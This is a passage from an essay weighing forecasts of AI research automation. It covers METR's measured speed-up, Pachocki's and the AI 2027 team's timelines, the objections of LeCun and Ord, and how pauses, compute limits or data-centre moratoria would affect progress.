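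But Naam's data are better evidence against imminent full automation than against the speed-up METR measured, because an assistant can make a researcher faster without replacing them. The size of that speed-up is less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

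### Who expects what

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. The company's internal model was already at 0.732. If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 counts as one tenfold increase, as before, the remaining distance is 0.7 to 2.4 tenfold steps of effective compute, depending on the unknown loss floor. At 8 to 10 months a step, that would take about six months to two years. At the pace of 2026, it would take less than six months.

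He also thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases this on the sudden run of mathematical results from OpenAI's better base model. He admits that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but argues that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

The comparison with mathematics is only partly encouraging, because a program can check a proof without training anything, whereas a new pretraining method needs test runs. A method that works in a small run may also fail in a large one, so many new ideas could end up waiting for chips. Pachocki presents 2027 as conceivable but does not forecast it.

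In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the boldest forecast. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

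METR's report was the main reason for the change. The team calculates from it that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that speed-up by November 2026. The team then extended several trends. The trend in how well models choose which research to pursue points to July or September 2027, the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its forecasting model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

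The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company over a short period. METR's range for the overall speed-up starts at 1.3-fold, and attributing 80 percent of that to AI would give an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2-fold. The team also says it doesn't yet know why its model was so far off.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measured progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. They also expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress, not counting any help from AI.

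Toby Ord, who argued that reinforcement learning scales badly, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. His forecast is most likely to fail if better methods arrive faster than costs rise.

The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He wants systems that predict events in an abstract form instead of word by word, and that learn from the consequences of their own actions. People learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driving system has needed over 200 million miles on the road.

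LeCun may be right about human-level AI even if language models make another tenfold jump by every measure in the first table. His claim is about what such models can eventually become, and he gives no date or score at which progress should stop. He also runs a company built on an alternative to them. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, describes it as plausible that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

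### Pauses and limits

Developers or governments could also delay a step that is technically possible. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after a further incident. Such pauses delay progress by less than their full length if chips keep arriving and research continues. With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that waits three months can start a run 1.5 times as large. Larsen and colleagues point out that the limit on loss that Pachocki proposes would have a similar weakness, because companies could store up unused methods and catch up quickly once the limit was lifted. They also think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on pretraining might not prevent the next jump. They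 would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

Restricting compute directly would slow developers less than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so a company that gives up half of its compute loses only one doubling, or about five months at fivefold annual growth. Delaying releases affects users more than developers. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, but the company already had the model. The same newsletter mentions that Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in Congress, has called for a national moratorium on AI data centres. A moratorium would do little to stop a training run on chips already installed, but it could delay the following tenfold step by years,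 since that step depends on data centres that haven't been built.
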